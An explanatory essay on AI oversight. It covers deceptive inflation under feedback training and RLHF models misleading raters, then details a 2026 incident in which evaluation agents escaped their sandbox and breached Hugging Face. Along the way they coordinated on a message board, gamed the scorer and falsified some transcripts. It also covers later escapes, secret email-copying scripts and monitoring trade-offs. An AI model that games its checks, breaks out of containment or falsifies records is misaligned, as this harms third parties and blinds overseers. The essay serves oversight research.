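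A trusting rater thinks that only one clean log in 30 hides a failure, so she gives each clean log 9.5 and each error 0. A suspicious rater knows that the agent has taken to hiding errors. She gives a clean log 4, which is what it is worth on average from such an agent. The third rater can see whether the agent hid anything:

| | Agent shows errors | Agent hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| True utility | 6 | 4 |
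| Average rating from the trusting rater | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| Average rating from the suspicious rater | 2.4 | 4 |
| Average rating from the rater who sees the hiding | 6 | 4 |

Training on the first rater's scores teaches the agent to hide errors. Surprisingly, so does training on the second rater's. She values clean logs correctly, but she can't tell an honest one from a doctored one, so she has to give both the same score, and an agent that hides errors produces more clean logs. One more line in the log would let her tell honest logs from doctored ones.

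Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation and prove that training on ratings produces it under certain conditions. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent gives up some true utility to make its good work more visible, for example by filling the log with details that nobody needs. Neither failure requires an intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high ratings.

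In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct. After training on human feedback, the model convinced people more often but was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

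Human raters can use AI to help them oversee other models, but help from a weaker model may not be enough. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play games in which one side oversees the other, then used the results to estimate how well trusted models could oversee a system 400 Elo points stronger. (Elo is the scale used to rate chess players, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to take about 91% of the points.) They estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate, but less than 14% of the time in each of the other three games, one of which was to find a flaw planted in a program. Games with a clear winner are only a rough guide to supervising real work, but the gap between debate and the other games suggests that overseers do better when the stronger system has to argue its case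 against an equally strong opponent.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, and had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. The technical report by OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

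| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that the rules did not allow. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service. They take it offline. |
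| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its own data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents and begin stopping the evaluation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |

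OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' part in the attack nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. For some of that time, the company thought it might be one of the victims. The incident is mainly an example of the information problem. Nobody ordered the agents to stop during the attack, so it does not show whether they would have obeyed.

The proxy was a passing score on the evaluation. The score did not account for other companies' property, so breaking into their systems did not lower an agent's score. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among these. Agents that could not raise their scores in the intended way looked for other ways, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in.

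OpenAI invited outsiders to examine why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many already had the answer they needed, but believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

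OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, and Hugging Face's investigators also believed that the attackers wanted the test's materials and reference solutions. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, while Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning in a large set of transcripts, which is better evidence of motive. Their evidence also has gaps. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that some activity went unrecorded and that the investigators used AI agents to help them review the rest.

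The belief about the scorer was false. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the effort did not improve the score. Overseers who watched the score would have seen nothing unusual.

The agents' written reasoning revealed much more. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, because they expected it to help the group find ways to cheat. This is a real case of an AI judging an action by people's standards without being motivated by those standards. People could have recognised the danger by reading what the agents wrote.

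Some people at OpenAI saw signs of it in late May, and there was an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. But the leaders who handled the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Even when an organisation has the information it needs, it can fail to recognise when to stop its agents if the people who have that information are not the ones who can stop them.

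How people classified the problem may also have mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the episode mainly as a security issue, and only later as models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. On 5 and 6 July, responders treated the agents' activity as a break-in and closed the route they had used. By 8 July, agents that still had the same reason to get out had found another route. If someone had asked what the agents were trying to achieve, the evaluation might have stayed off.

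Sources disagree somewhat about how far overseers can trust the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both found that the attempts were aimed at the automated scorer rather than human investigators, but falsified transcripts would also mislead an overseer who relied on them.

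### What has come out since

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write down as they work. It calculates that its present monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their performance on it is weak evidence of how they would do on an unfamiliar one.

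An episode on 20 September is a better test. It is described in a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack and other incidents. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, an agent left its closed environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, the complaint alleges, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is right, OpenAI had largely solved detection in that case, and the delay came between detecting the problem and acting on it.

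The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had made 27 such incidents public. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* adds that the state accuses the company of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety measures. No court has tested these claims, and the 80 incidents were not necessarily successful attacks.

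Two days after the suit, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's suggestion that training against malicious instructions may have caused this. Overseers learned of the danger before any harm occurred, but could not say with confidence what had caused it.

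The same article cites a United Nations scientific panel, which defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. By that definition, OpenAI failed to constrain its agents in July. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have stopped them, because for most of the time it did not know there was anything to stop.

### Measures, speed and the power to undo

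Overseers need at least one measure that the agent is not trying to raise. In July, the useful signs were unusual network traffic, a service that crashed under heavy use, and the agents' reasoning, none of which was part of the score. OpenAI plans wider use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during training. This may well reduce such behaviour, but if designers train agents against the same monitor that overseers rely on, the agents may learn to avoid detection without changing their conduct. Designers should therefore keep some monitors out of training.

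Security alarms also detect only certain kinds of harm. Breaking into a server leaves traces that engineers were looking for long before AI agents existed. A tutoring system that wears down its pupils' curiosity triggers no such alarm, so an education ministry would still have to send people into classrooms to detect the harm.

People cannot watch fast systems unaided. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One person spending half a minute on each would need nearly 15 working weeks to read them. Other AI systems can read them, but also make mistakes. Wijk and colleagues used a classifier to sort the messages, and had to merge two categories because the classifier was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter the logs.

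An overseer has to check a faster system more often and respond to it more quickly. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 150 an hour. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and gives them another 30 minutes to decide. At July's average rate, agents would take about 150 more actions in that hour, and about 300 in the two hours that the September run allegedly continued.

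Whether 150 actions are too many depends on how many of them people can undo. OpenAI could rebuild its servers, and Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials. But agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of data that has been public. The closed environment was supposed to make mistakes harmless by containing their effects. Once the agents got out, overseers who had planned for reversible errors faced some permanent ones, so they needed to know about the escape sooner than anything else.

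### Stopping on suspicion

On 27 June, responders knew that agents in an evaluation were doing things they should not have been able to do. They did not know that this would lead to an attack on another company, and the evaluation continued. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

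This will mean more false alarms. Suppose that an unnecessary pause loses 1 unit of value and an incident that nobody stops loses 100. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above about 1%. Suppose also that one run in a thousand is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 90% of dangerous runs and 2% of harmless ones. Over a thousand runs, it raises an average of about 20 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. Only about 4% of its flags are real, but pausing on all of them loses about 20 units and prevents an average loss of 90, for a net gain of about 70.

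If staff review each flag before they pause anything, and correctly dismiss 80% of the false alarms, the review is worth having only if they wrongly dismiss fewer than about 18% of the real ones. The net gain rises to 77 if they wrongly dismiss 10%, but falls to 59 if they wrongly dismiss 30%. Reviewers who have just seen twenty false alarms in a row may struggle to meet that standard, and the advice of 27 June shows how reasonable a wrong dismissal can look at the time.

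A loss of 1 unit per pause is reasonable for an evaluation, since nobody outside the company depends on it. Even there, pauses add up, and OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs after July. Stopping a system that hospitals or power companies use could do serious harm. If each wrongful pause there caused a loss of 50 units instead of 1, the same monitor's false alarms would cause a loss of 1,000 units to prevent a loss of 90. Operators would need a far more accurate monitor or a milder response than full shutdown. They might cut off the system's internet access, or require a person's approval for anything irreversible, while someone investigates the alarm.
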